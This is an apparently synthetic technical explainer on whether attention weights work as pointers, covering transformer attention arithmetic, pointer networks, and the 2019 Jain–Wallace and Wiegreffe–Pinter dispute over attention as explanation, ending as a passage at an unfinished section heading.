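# Reading attention weights as pointers: soft and hard attention, and the dispute over attention as explanation

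## What is an attention weight, and what would it mean for one to be a pointer?

Attention is a mechanism in artificial neural networks that lets the computation at one position in an input draw on information from other positions. It spread through machine translation in the mid-2010s and is the central component of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. For each position in a text, an attention unit computes a set of attention weights, one for every position it can draw on. The weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Anyone with access to the model can plot them as a heatmap over the words, and a simple way to read the plot is to take a large weight as a sign that the model drew on that word.

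In programming, a pointer is a value that gives the address of a location in memory. A program follows the pointer and gets whatever is stored there. The pointer reading of attention treats a large weight as a sign that the model selected a position and fetched what was there. This reading is sometimes right, but it is very easy to assume without checking, and in 2019 researchers openly disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions at all. Telling when the pointer reading is right requires a little arithmetic first.

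### From query to weight to output

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the standard form of attention. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer computes a result from this vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An attention layer contains several heads, which are separate attention units with their own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer and 512 numbers at each position.

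A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors. The query encodes what the position is looking for, the key encodes what other positions can match it on, and the value is what the position hands over when another position attends to it. For a reading position $i$ and a candidate position $j$, the head then computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

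The first quantity is the attention score, which is the dot product of the query and key divided by the square root of the key's dimension, $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores leave the next step, softmax, with almost no gradient. The second quantity is the attention weight. Softmax computes the weights by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so they are positive and sum to 1. The third is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps that sum to a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at position $i$.

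In a toy example with invented numbers, a text has three tokens, "Ann", "Bob" and "she", and a head computes attention weights for the query token "she". Its query is (4, 0, 0, 0). Keys have four entries, so the head divides each dot product by the square root of four, which is 2.

| Position | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.867 | (1, 0) |
| Bob | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.117 | (0, 1) |
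| she | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.016 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.867, 0.117), which is mostly Ann's value with some of Bob's. Suppose the output matrix doubles both numbers. Then the head adds (1.73, 0.23) to the residual stream at "she", and later layers can use that vector in resolving who "she" refers to.

Bob still gets some weight, because softmax never returns an exact zero. Every visible position therefore contributes something, which is why this kind of attention is called soft. (In a language model, the visible positions are the current one and those before it; the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity.) Theorists also study hard attention, in which unselected positions get a weight of exactly zero.

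### Where a head looks and what it moves

If we keep the example's queries, keys and values but use an output matrix that discards the first number and doubles the second, the weights stay the same, with 87% on Ann, and a heatmap of them would look identical. But the head now adds (0, 0.23), all of which comes from Bob.

The example works because the four matrices split into two pairs with separate jobs. The query and key matrices form the query-key pathway, which determines the attention weights and therefore where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the value-output pathway, which determines what the head takes from an attended position and what effect that has at the destination. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of small transformers on this split. It describes a head as moving information from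 one token's residual stream to another's, and shows that the choice of source is completely separable from what the head reads there and how it writes it.

They also give a way to see the split, which is to run the model once to record each head's weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified transformers they study, which have only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so one can add up what each token contributed along each path. The weights are multipliers in that sum, so a weight alone doesn't determine the size of a contribution.

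This separation causes errors in one-layer models. If a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its value-output pathway makes "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever it attends to "keep", the head raises the odds of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The attending token affects the head's output from "keep" only by changing how strongly the head attends to it. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their models.

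Attention weights are harder to interpret in models with more layers, because later heads use the residual stream that earlier heads write into. An earlier head can change a later head's queries or keys, and therefore where the later head attends. It can also change the values, so the later head may attend to one position and pick up information that the earlier head moved there from another.

### Where the pointer reading came from

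People were reading attention weights as locations before transformers existed. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio worked on translation systems made of two recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and carry a state from each word to the next. Usually, the first network compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and translation quality dropped on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues instead kept one vector per source word, called an annotation, and had the second network compute a new weighted sum of the annotations for each word it produced.

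Translation researchers already used the idea of alignment, which means matching each word of a translation to the source word it came from. Bahdanau and colleagues described the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ in these terms, as the probability that target word $i$ translates source word $j$. They plotted the weights for four English sentences with French translations. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order, but it left the diagonal where the word order differed. For "zone économique européenne", the large weights fell on "Area", then "Economic", then "European", reversing the English order.

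The new model also translated better than the older design. When both were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, it scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations, and the older design scored 17.82. This is solid evidence that the mechanism helps. The claim that the weights are alignments rested on four plots that looked right to people who know French and English. The training data did not include correct alignments.

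Two details in the paper fit badly with a simple lookup. One is that to translate "the man" as "l'homme", the model needs information from both "the" and "man" to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". Bahdanau and colleagues rightly count this as a strength of soft alignment for translation. The other is that the first network reads the sentence in both directions, so each annotation contains information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its own position. A large weight on annotation 5 is therefore not the same as a large weight on word 5.

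*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) introduced the vocabulary of memory and addresses the same year. Its system couples a neural network to an external memory, a table in which each row is a location. To read, the network emits one weight per row, all between 0 and 1 and summing to 1, and gets back the weighted sum of the rows. An ordinary computer reads a single location, but Graves and colleagues deliberately made their reads "blurry" because gradient descent, the usual training method, needs small changes in the weights to produce small changes in the result.

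The network has two ways to find a row. In content-based addressing, it outputs a key, compares the key with every row, multiplies the similarities by an adjustable strength and applies softmax. In location-based addressing, it shifts its previous weights up or down the table. The second method matters for a task like multiplying x by y, where the values are arbitrary and the program needs to find them by name or place. A shift with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 spreads a focus on one row over three, and repeated shifts blur it further. The network therefore also learns to sharpen its focus by raising each weight to a power and rescaling. With a power of 2, the middle row's weight rises from 0.8 to about 0.97.

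*Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016) split every memory cell into a trainable address vector and a separate content vector, which comes close to the transformer's keys and values. It also suggests three useful terms. The address is the tag at a position, the pointer is the matching tag at the position that needs the information, and the payload is what comes back when the two match. In a transformer head, the key would supply the address, the query the pointer, and the value the payload. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) continues the original line of work with a version that retains both kinds of addressing and starts with all its weight on the first cell.

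In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) applies the memory view to current transformers and says that attention is closest to a clean lookup under two conditions. The keys must be nearly at right angles to one another, so that a query that matches one key does not partly match another, and a few positions must get most of the weight. In real models, keys overlap, heads serve several functions at once, and weights often spread widely, so Dhayalkar treats attention's resemblance to a lookup as a matter of degree. The conditions are sensible, but the paper is conceptual and reports no measurements of them.

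### The case where the reading is true by construction

In one family of models, attention weights are pointers by design. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, studied problems whose answers consist of items from the input. One was finding the convex hull, the smallest convex polygon around a set of points, where the answer is a list of some of those points. They first tried the kind of attention used in translation, inspected the weights, and saw that attention was "pointing" at the correct answer in the input. So they dropped the weighted sum and made the softmax distribution the output. If the weight on point 4 is 0.9, the model gives point 4 a probability of 0.9 of being the next item in the answer.

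On sets of 50 points, this network produced exactly the right polygon 72.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the recurrent model with ordinary attention and 1.9% for the one without attention. Because the gain came from changing what the weight does, it doesn't show whether the weights in the ordinary attention model had been working as pointers.

According to *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020), pointer networks and ordinary attention share almost all of their implementation, but every pointing step in a pointer network has a label, so the weights can be right or wrong. Ordinary attention weights are usually neither, because they are internal to the model and are used to make a later prediction.

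Even in a pointer network, the attention weights are only guaranteed to identify which item the model selected. They may not explain why the model selected it, because the scores come from recurrent states that also carry information about other items.

*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea to language modelling, where the next word may or may not have appeared already. The model spreads its weights over recent words and one extra slot, the sentinel. The sentinel's weight goes to an ordinary prediction over the whole vocabulary. For each recent word, the model sums the weights at all the places where it occurs and adds the total to the probability that the word comes next. The normalising factors cancel, so a weight of 0.3 on an earlier "Obama" adds exactly 0.3 to the probability that the next word is "Obama".

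Merity and colleagues also give an example, which they credit to earlier work, of what can go wrong when a model averages instead. If "January" and "March" get equal weight, soft attention blends their vectors, and the vector closest to the blend may be the one for "February", even though that word isn't in the text. A pointer model can only output "January" or "March" in this case.

A transformer head uses its attention weights for averaging. Each weight multiplies a value vector, and the sum of these products passes through the output matrix. The result is added to the residual stream, along with the outputs of the other heads and of the feed-forward layers (which process each position separately), and later layers may or may not use it. GPT-3, which Elhage and colleagues give as an example of a large modern model, has 96 layers. Vaswani and colleagues did suggest that, as a side benefit,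 self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". They observed, again by looking at plots, that many heads appeared to follow the grammar and meaning of sentences.

### What a pointer reading has to claim

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either without being the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the program made the prediction.

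They also argue that human judgement has no place in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Much of what made attention heatmaps attractive therefore doesn't count as evidence that they are faithful. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and think the claim needs testing even when the model's design makes it seem obvious. Because every explanation simplifies, a counterexample can nearly always be found, so they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input than require perfect faithfulness. How to measure this is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on different indirect measures, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

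For the pointer reading, at least, it is possible to say what one would have to test. The working definition used from here on is home-made and does not come from any of these papers. A large attention weight works as a pointer when four things hold:

1. The weight falls on one position, or on a definite set of positions. Equal weights on every earlier "Obama" can pass, because all of them hold the same answer. Equal weights on "January" and "March" fail if the task is to fetch one month.
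2. The position stores the information that the reading ascribes to it. If the claim is that the head fetched the word at position 5, then the vector at position 5 has to hold that word's identity in a form the head can use.
3. The value-output pathway carries that information. In the toy example, the output matrix that discards the first number fails here, whatever the weight on Ann.
4. Changing the pointer changes what the head fetches, and the model's output changes with it.

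A heatmap is relevant only to condition 1. Testing condition 4 requires an experiment on the running model, commonly ablation or activation patching. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activations (the numbers it produces on a given input) with zeros or with their average over a dataset, to see what the model then gets wrong. Activation patching replaces them with the activations from a run on a different input, to see how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying an activation from the first run into the second shifts the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

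Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer patching to zeroing for most purposes because it is more specific. Zeroing an activation disturbs everything it encodes, including the language of the prompt and the fact that the sentence is about a place. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. They also warn that the direction matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary.

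In the toy example, the natural test is to run the model on "Ann", "Bob", "he" and copy the query at "he", say (0, 4, 0, 0), into the run that ends in "she". This swaps the scores for Ann and Bob, so Bob gets 87% of the weight. With the output matrix that doubles both numbers, the head's contribution changes from (1.73, 0.23) to (0.23, 1.73), matching the shift in attention. With the other output matrix, the same patch changes the contribution from (0, 0.23) to (0, 1.73). Because the output changes here too, someone who checked only for a change might conclude that the head had been passing on Ann's information before the patch, when it had been passing on only a little of Bob's.

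## What did "Attention is not Explanation" and its 2019 reply show?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (June 2019), Jain and Wallace ran this kind of test on trained text models. They overrode the attention weights, left everything else alone, and checked whether the prediction changed. Often it barely did, and they concluded that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (November 2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the experiments didn't support such a broad conclusion, and ran four tests of their own.

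Jain and Wiegreffe, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, both became interested in the question through medical text, as they explain in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), a talk they gave together four years later. Jain wanted to help curators find the relevant parts of a document. Wiegreffe had worked on a system that assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes and showed the passage supporting each code. In both cases, someone might act on the highlighted words, so it matters whether the model used them.

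### One attention layer over an LSTM

The models in the dispute are much simpler than transformers. Each has a single attention layer with one head, on top of an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose learned gates control how much of its running state it keeps and how much of each new word it adds. Jain and Wallace used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, as the first network in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system did. The vector at "waste" in a film review can therefore contain information from anywhere in the review.

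With $h_t$ for the state at position $t$ and $Q$ for the query, the rest of the model is

$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 Q), \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}(s), \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t a_t h_t\Big).$$

A small network computes the attention score $s_t$, although using a dot product instead gave comparable results. In question answering, the query encodes the question. A film review comes with no question, so the query in a plain classifier is either a learned constant or absent, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) explains. There is no separate value matrix, so the same state determines the attention score and goes into the weighted sum. The classifier, $\theta$, receives only that sum.

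For a yes-or-no task, one can move $\theta$ inside the sum and write

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t a_t c_t\Big), \qquad c_t = \theta \cdot h_t .$$

Each position now has one number, $c_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these numbers, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a probability.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention faithfully explains predictions, the weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters. Different weights should also lead to different predictions, because otherwise a heatmap of those weights would explain the prediction just as well. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news topics, tweets about drug side effects, hospital discharge summaries, question answering, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither).

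### Do the weights match other measures of importance?

"Attention is not Explanation" used two measures of a word's importance besides its attention weight. Leave-one-out deletes a word, reruns the model and records how much the output changes. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a very small change in the input at that word. The paper held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the gradient shows how much the word matters given those weights.

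"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by importance, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

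They also trained models that replace the LSTM with a simple layer, which they call the averaging encoder. It processes each word separately, so $h_t$ depends only on word $t$. The table gives mean values of $\tau$ for some of their tasks. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the negative class and the second is for the positive class.

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
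|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| CNN (question answering) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
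| bAbI 2 (question answering) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

In "Attention is not Explanation", the mean correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged across tasks from 0.08 to 0.47 for the LSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. The paper attributes this difference to the LSTM mixing words together before the attention layer. The LSTM's attention weights apply to states that any word in the text may have influenced, but a heatmap displays them as if they belonged to the original words. The averaging encoder doesn't mix words before the attention layer, so its weights match the gradients more closely.

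The averaging encoder's gradients should correlate somewhat with attention by construction. If $h_t$ depends only on word $t$ and the weights are fixed, the gradient at word $t$ is $a_t$ times another factor. Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, because the model recomputes its attention after each deletion. The averaging encoder still had the higher correlation on that test, by about 0.375 on average, so the explanation holds.

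Wiegreffe and Pinter found these experiments convincing, but there are still reasons to be careful with the numbers. Kendall's $\tau$ gives every pair of words the same importance, and a discharge summary in the Diabetes data has 1,858 tokens on average, most of them irrelevant to the diagnosis. How two measures rank one irrelevant word against another is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but replied that noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either (except on the inference task). They left open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

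Their table gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. The mean correlation $\tau$ between attention weights and gradients is 0.38 for patients with diabetes and 0.37 for film reviews. $\tau$ therefore barely differs between the two tasks, even though the diabetes task is the paper's clearest case where changing the weights changes the prediction.

Later work also cast doubt on judging explanation methods by whether they agree. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes a 2021 study in which Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods. They found only slight agreement among the methods and concluded that researchers should not use consistency between them as a test. If established methods also disagree with one another, a low correlation is weaker evidence about attention in particular.

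### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights among its positions at random 100 times, keeping the LSTM states fixed, and took the median change in the output. For many texts, this change was close to zero even though one word had a large weight.

One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a film review by someone who thinks about leaving after 15 minutes and ends up calling the film a waste of time. The model gives it 0.01, meaning it is almost certainly negative. The learned weights highlight "waste", but randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also constructed a set of weights that highlights "was", and the prediction was still 0.01. In their view, "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction.

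They found such weights with a search. In simplified form, it looks for weights $\tilde a$ that solve

$$\max_{\tilde a}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde a, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde a), \hat y(a)\big) \le \epsilon .$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are by comparing each with their average. It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when no position has weight in both sets. As a rough guide, moving a share $p$ of the weight to positions that had none, and leaving the rest in place, gives a divergence of $0.69p$. The total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes to each one add up. The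 full version searches for several sets of weights at once and also favors sets that differ from one another.

For many texts, the search got close to the 0.69 ceiling, so attention could go almost entirely to other words while the prediction stayed within the tolerance. This was only slightly harder when the learned weights were concentrated on one word.

The formula with $c_t$ shows how this can happen. A prediction of 0.01 means that the weighted average of the $c_t$ is about −4.6. Suppose the LSTM has spread the review's negative tone over many positions, so that $c_t$ is about −4.6 at both "was" and "waste". Then moving weight from one to the other barely changes the prediction. Or suppose one state has a $c_t$ of −9.2 and another has 0. Splitting the weight equally between them also gives 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out how much freedom this leaves, and they were not surprised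 that the search succeeded. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and therefore 179 weights, and fixing their total and the weighted average removes only two degrees of freedom.

The Diabetes task was the main exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, and the search had trouble finding very different weights that kept it. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in these summaries are near-certain signs of diabetes, and the prediction drops if the model doesn't attend to them. Summaries for patients without diabetes have no such words, and the search easily found very different weights that kept the prediction.

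In some question-answering examples, by contrast, Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that the altered weights select another occurrence of the correct answer word. In one example, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The altered weights would select John's "garden" instead of Sandra's, and the output changed by only 0.003. This is close to the case of equal weights on every earlier "Obama" in a pointer model, since the different positions hold the same answer.

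### The objections in the reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, which computes them with parameters learned together with the LSTM and the classifier. People trusted heatmaps because training had led the model to attend to the highlighted words, and overriding the weights removes that connection. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so they never produced a single model that would attend in these odd ways across a whole dataset.

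This objection is stronger against some of the conclusions than others. Overriding the weights is a reasonable way to find out whether this model's prediction depended on attending to "waste", and activation patching relies on the same kind of override. Bastings and Filippova report a broader objection from Grimsley and colleagues, that nobody can intervene on attention while keeping everything else in a deep network constant. But in these models, Jain and Wallace did at least keep constant all the states that go into the weighted sum.

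The objection is valid against treating the altered weights as an explanation equal to the learned ones, because the model attended to "waste" and never to "was". Jain and Wallace concede that the altered weights might be unlikely under the attention layer itself.

The other objection is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention offers "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding a second one doesn't refute the first. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this: they accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but think the model should then highlight all of them. Jain and Wiegreffe's talk summarises the blog posts that the two sides exchanged, in which Jain agreed that there can be several valid causes and asked whether attention shows which one the model used.

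The two papers disagree less on this point than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter think uniqueness is irrelevant if an explanation only has to be plausible to people. But for faithful explanations, they find the uniqueness requirement well defined and worth testing. They write that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, analysing attention has not explained how the model gets from inputs to outputs.

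The film review is also a poor example of two equally good explanations. If the review had contained both "waste" and "dreadful", either word might have been enough for a negative prediction, and highlighting only one would be incomplete but not wrong. But "was" doesn't indicate whether a film is good, so attending to it can only work because the state at that position contains information from the rest of the review. The example is therefore better evidence that the LSTM mixes information from different words than that the review has two explanations.

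### Four tests of the weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter kept the same LSTM design and most of the yes-or-no classification tasks. They first tested whether the models need attention at all by training a version with uniform weights, in which every position gets the same share, and comparing F1 scores. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds, and its maximum is 1.

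"Attention is not not Explanation" compared models with learned attention to models with uniform weights. With uniform weights, F1 fell only slightly on AG News (0.964 to 0.960) and 20 Newsgroups (0.942 to 0.934), so the paper dropped both datasets, on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". It kept SST as a borderline case (0.831 to 0.822). The drops were larger on IMDb (0.902 to 0.879), Diabetes (0.775 to 0.706) and Anemia (0.938 to 0.899), where the task is to tell chronic from acute anaemia in discharge summaries.

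This baseline takes little compute, and it changes how the earlier results should be read. The lowest correlations that Jain and Wallace reported, 0.08 with gradients and 0.05 with leave-one-out, both came from 20 Newsgroups, where attention adds very little. But the uniform model trains with uniform weights from the start, so its LSTM can learn to make the useful information available everywhere. The comparison therefore shows whether a model can do the task without learned attention, but a model trained with attention may still use it.

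"Attention is not not Explanation" next trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters, to see how much attention varies between ordinary training runs before calling any difference adversarial. On SST, the weights were surprisingly similar from seed to seed. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely, so finding very different weights for them by search is less impressive.

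One can also read this result as evidence against attention as explanation. If ordinary models trained on the same data attend to different places for the same patients, a heatmap describes at most the one model that produced it. Jain and Wiegreffe say in their talk that the large variation between seeds, together with the small differences in prediction, could count against using attention for faithful explanation.

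The third test answers their own complaint that no single model produced the altered weights. They trained an adversary, a complete new model with its own LSTM and attention layer, to copy the original model's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each text, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_{\text{adv}}, \hat y_{\text{base}}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(a_{\text{adv}} \,\|\, a_{\text{base}}),$$

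where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is another measure of how far apart two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary gains by moving its attention.

The adversaries predicted well. On IMDb, one had an F1 of 0.906, slightly above the original model's 0.902, with an average divergence of 0.405. By the rough guide above, that divergence is like moving 58% of the weight to positions that had none. On Diabetes, an adversary matched the original's F1 of 0.775 at a divergence of 0.409.

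At higher $\lambda$, the results differ by task. On IMDb, an adversary at a divergence of 0.691, almost the maximum, still had an F1 of 0.888. On Diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646 and to 0.645 at the maximum. So on film reviews, a model can attend almost entirely to other words and lose little more than 0.01 of F1, which supports Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they add that searching separately for each text greatly exaggerates how easy it is. For a review that praises the "brilliant and moving performances" in a film, the separate search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

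The last test uses attention weights outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a word-level classifier, which processes each word without information about its neighbours and then takes a weighted sum. They supplied the weights from outside and compared four kinds: uniform weights, weights the word-level model had learned itself, weights from the original LSTM model, and weights from a trained adversary. If the LSTM's weights mark words that are informative on their own, they should help the classifier. The table also repeats the two LSTM results from the uniform-weights test, and all the numbers are F1 scores.

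| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-level, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-level, its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-level, from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-level, from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

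On all four tasks, the word-level model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it scored 0.753 on Diabetes, compared with 0.404 with uniform weights. On every task, it also beat the LSTM with uniform weights, although it does not use context. This is the best evidence in either paper that learned attention weights are not arbitrary.

The adversary's weights did much worse than the originals on three of the tasks, but just as well on Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few telltale words make the original weights hard to replace on Anemia, so the adversary there stayed closer to the original, with a divergence of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the other tasks. That difference is small for such a large exception. Another likely factor is that even uniform weights score 0.873 on Anemia, which leaves little room for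 any weights to help.

The test shows that the weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but it doesn't show that any particular heatmap is faithful. Weights can be useful to a second model without showing how the first model reached its prediction. They may also give the second model some information about context, which it is supposed to lack, because the LSTM reads the whole text before computing the weights.

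### "This position was read" and "this word explains the prediction"

The IMDb adversary had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original model's, at the setting that supplied the weights for the word-level test. But the word-level model got only 0.700 with the same weights, well below the 0.863 it got with uniform ones.

This is probably because the adversary's LSTM and attention layer learned together. The LSTM can move information between positions, so it can make the review's tone available wherever the adversary will attend, even if the word there is "by" or "and". The adversary's weights then correctly show where its classifier gets its information, and they mislead only readers who take them to be about the words. This is an inference from the scores, since neither paper directly checked what the states contained.

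The dispute involves two claims, and the narrower one is that the model read a certain position. In these models, that follows from the equations, because the classifier receives only the weighted sum. A weight of 0.9 on position 40 means that the state at position 40 is multiplied by 0.9 in the sum, while all the other states share the remaining 0.1. None of the experiments in the two papers, including the shuffles, counts against this. If a program stores the same number at two addresses, swapping a pointer to one for a pointer to the other gives the same result, but the program still read the address its original pointer gave.

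The broader claim, that the word at position 40 explains the prediction, needs much more to be true. The state at that position has to be mainly about that word, $c_{40}$ has to favour the class that the model predicted, and the prediction has to depend on the attention to that position. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a summary for general readers, give an example of how the first condition can fail. The vector at "movie" might be only 80% "movie", with the other 20% from "the" and "good", so it would be misleading to say that a large weight on it shows the importance of "movie" alone.

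Jain and Wallace were testing the broader claim, and their evidence against it is good for LSTM classifiers. On most of their tasks, an attention heatmap is not enough to show that the highlighted words produced the prediction. Their title goes further than this evidence. Attention clearly affected the Diabetes model, where overriding it changed the predictions and removing it lowered F1 by 0.07.

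Of the four conditions for a pointer, their experiments bear mostly on the second, about what the position stores, and the fourth, about whether moving the pointer changes the output. When the output doesn't change, the cause may be that many positions hold much the same information. Later work by Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), as described by Bastings and Filippova, gives this some support. They found that LSTM states at different positions were very similar. When they trained the states to differ more, erasing attended positions changed the model's decisions more easily.

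Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights contain real information about words, at least on tasks where attention helps, and that one should check whether it helps before arguing about what it explains. They neither showed nor claimed that an LSTM heatmap is a faithful explanation. Their trained adversary is also weaker evidence for either side than it may seem. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this kind of test rests on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. If the adversary stores its information in different places from the original, the two models can agree on every prediction while each one's weights correctly show which positions it used. Jain and Wallace's shuffles rest on a similar assumption, that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.

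In light of this debate, Bastings and Filippova recommend finding out which input words mattered with methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients or deleting words, because these take into account the whole computation from the words to the output. Attention weights describe a single point in that computation, where the states may already combine information from several words. They still consider it worthwhile to study what attention does inside a model.

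Researchers still cite the reply to justify using attention heatmaps as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), a paper on predicting which laws apply to a court case, cites the argument that attention is *an* explanation and concludes that its own attention scores over sentences "definitely provide some useful explanation". This misplaces the burden of proof, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument removes one reason for rejecting a heatmap but gives no reason to accept one. They urged researchers to run the tests on their own models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion from Jain and Wallace, that observing an attention pattern doesn't prove the pattern was necessary. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*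 (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that most of the evidence in the original dispute came from classifiers.

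## Does the dispute carry over from recurrent networks to transformers?

Attention heatmaps from LSTM classifiers are hard to trust for two reasons. The LSTM mixes information across words before the attention layer, and in single-text tasks the query is the same for every input. Transformers also mix information across positions in each layer before the next one attends, but each position computes its own query, so the LSTM results may not hold for transformers. Researchers began testing other tasks and transformers later in 2019, and more recent work has questioned the measures of importance that researchers were comparing attention with.

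### Removing attention until the decision flips

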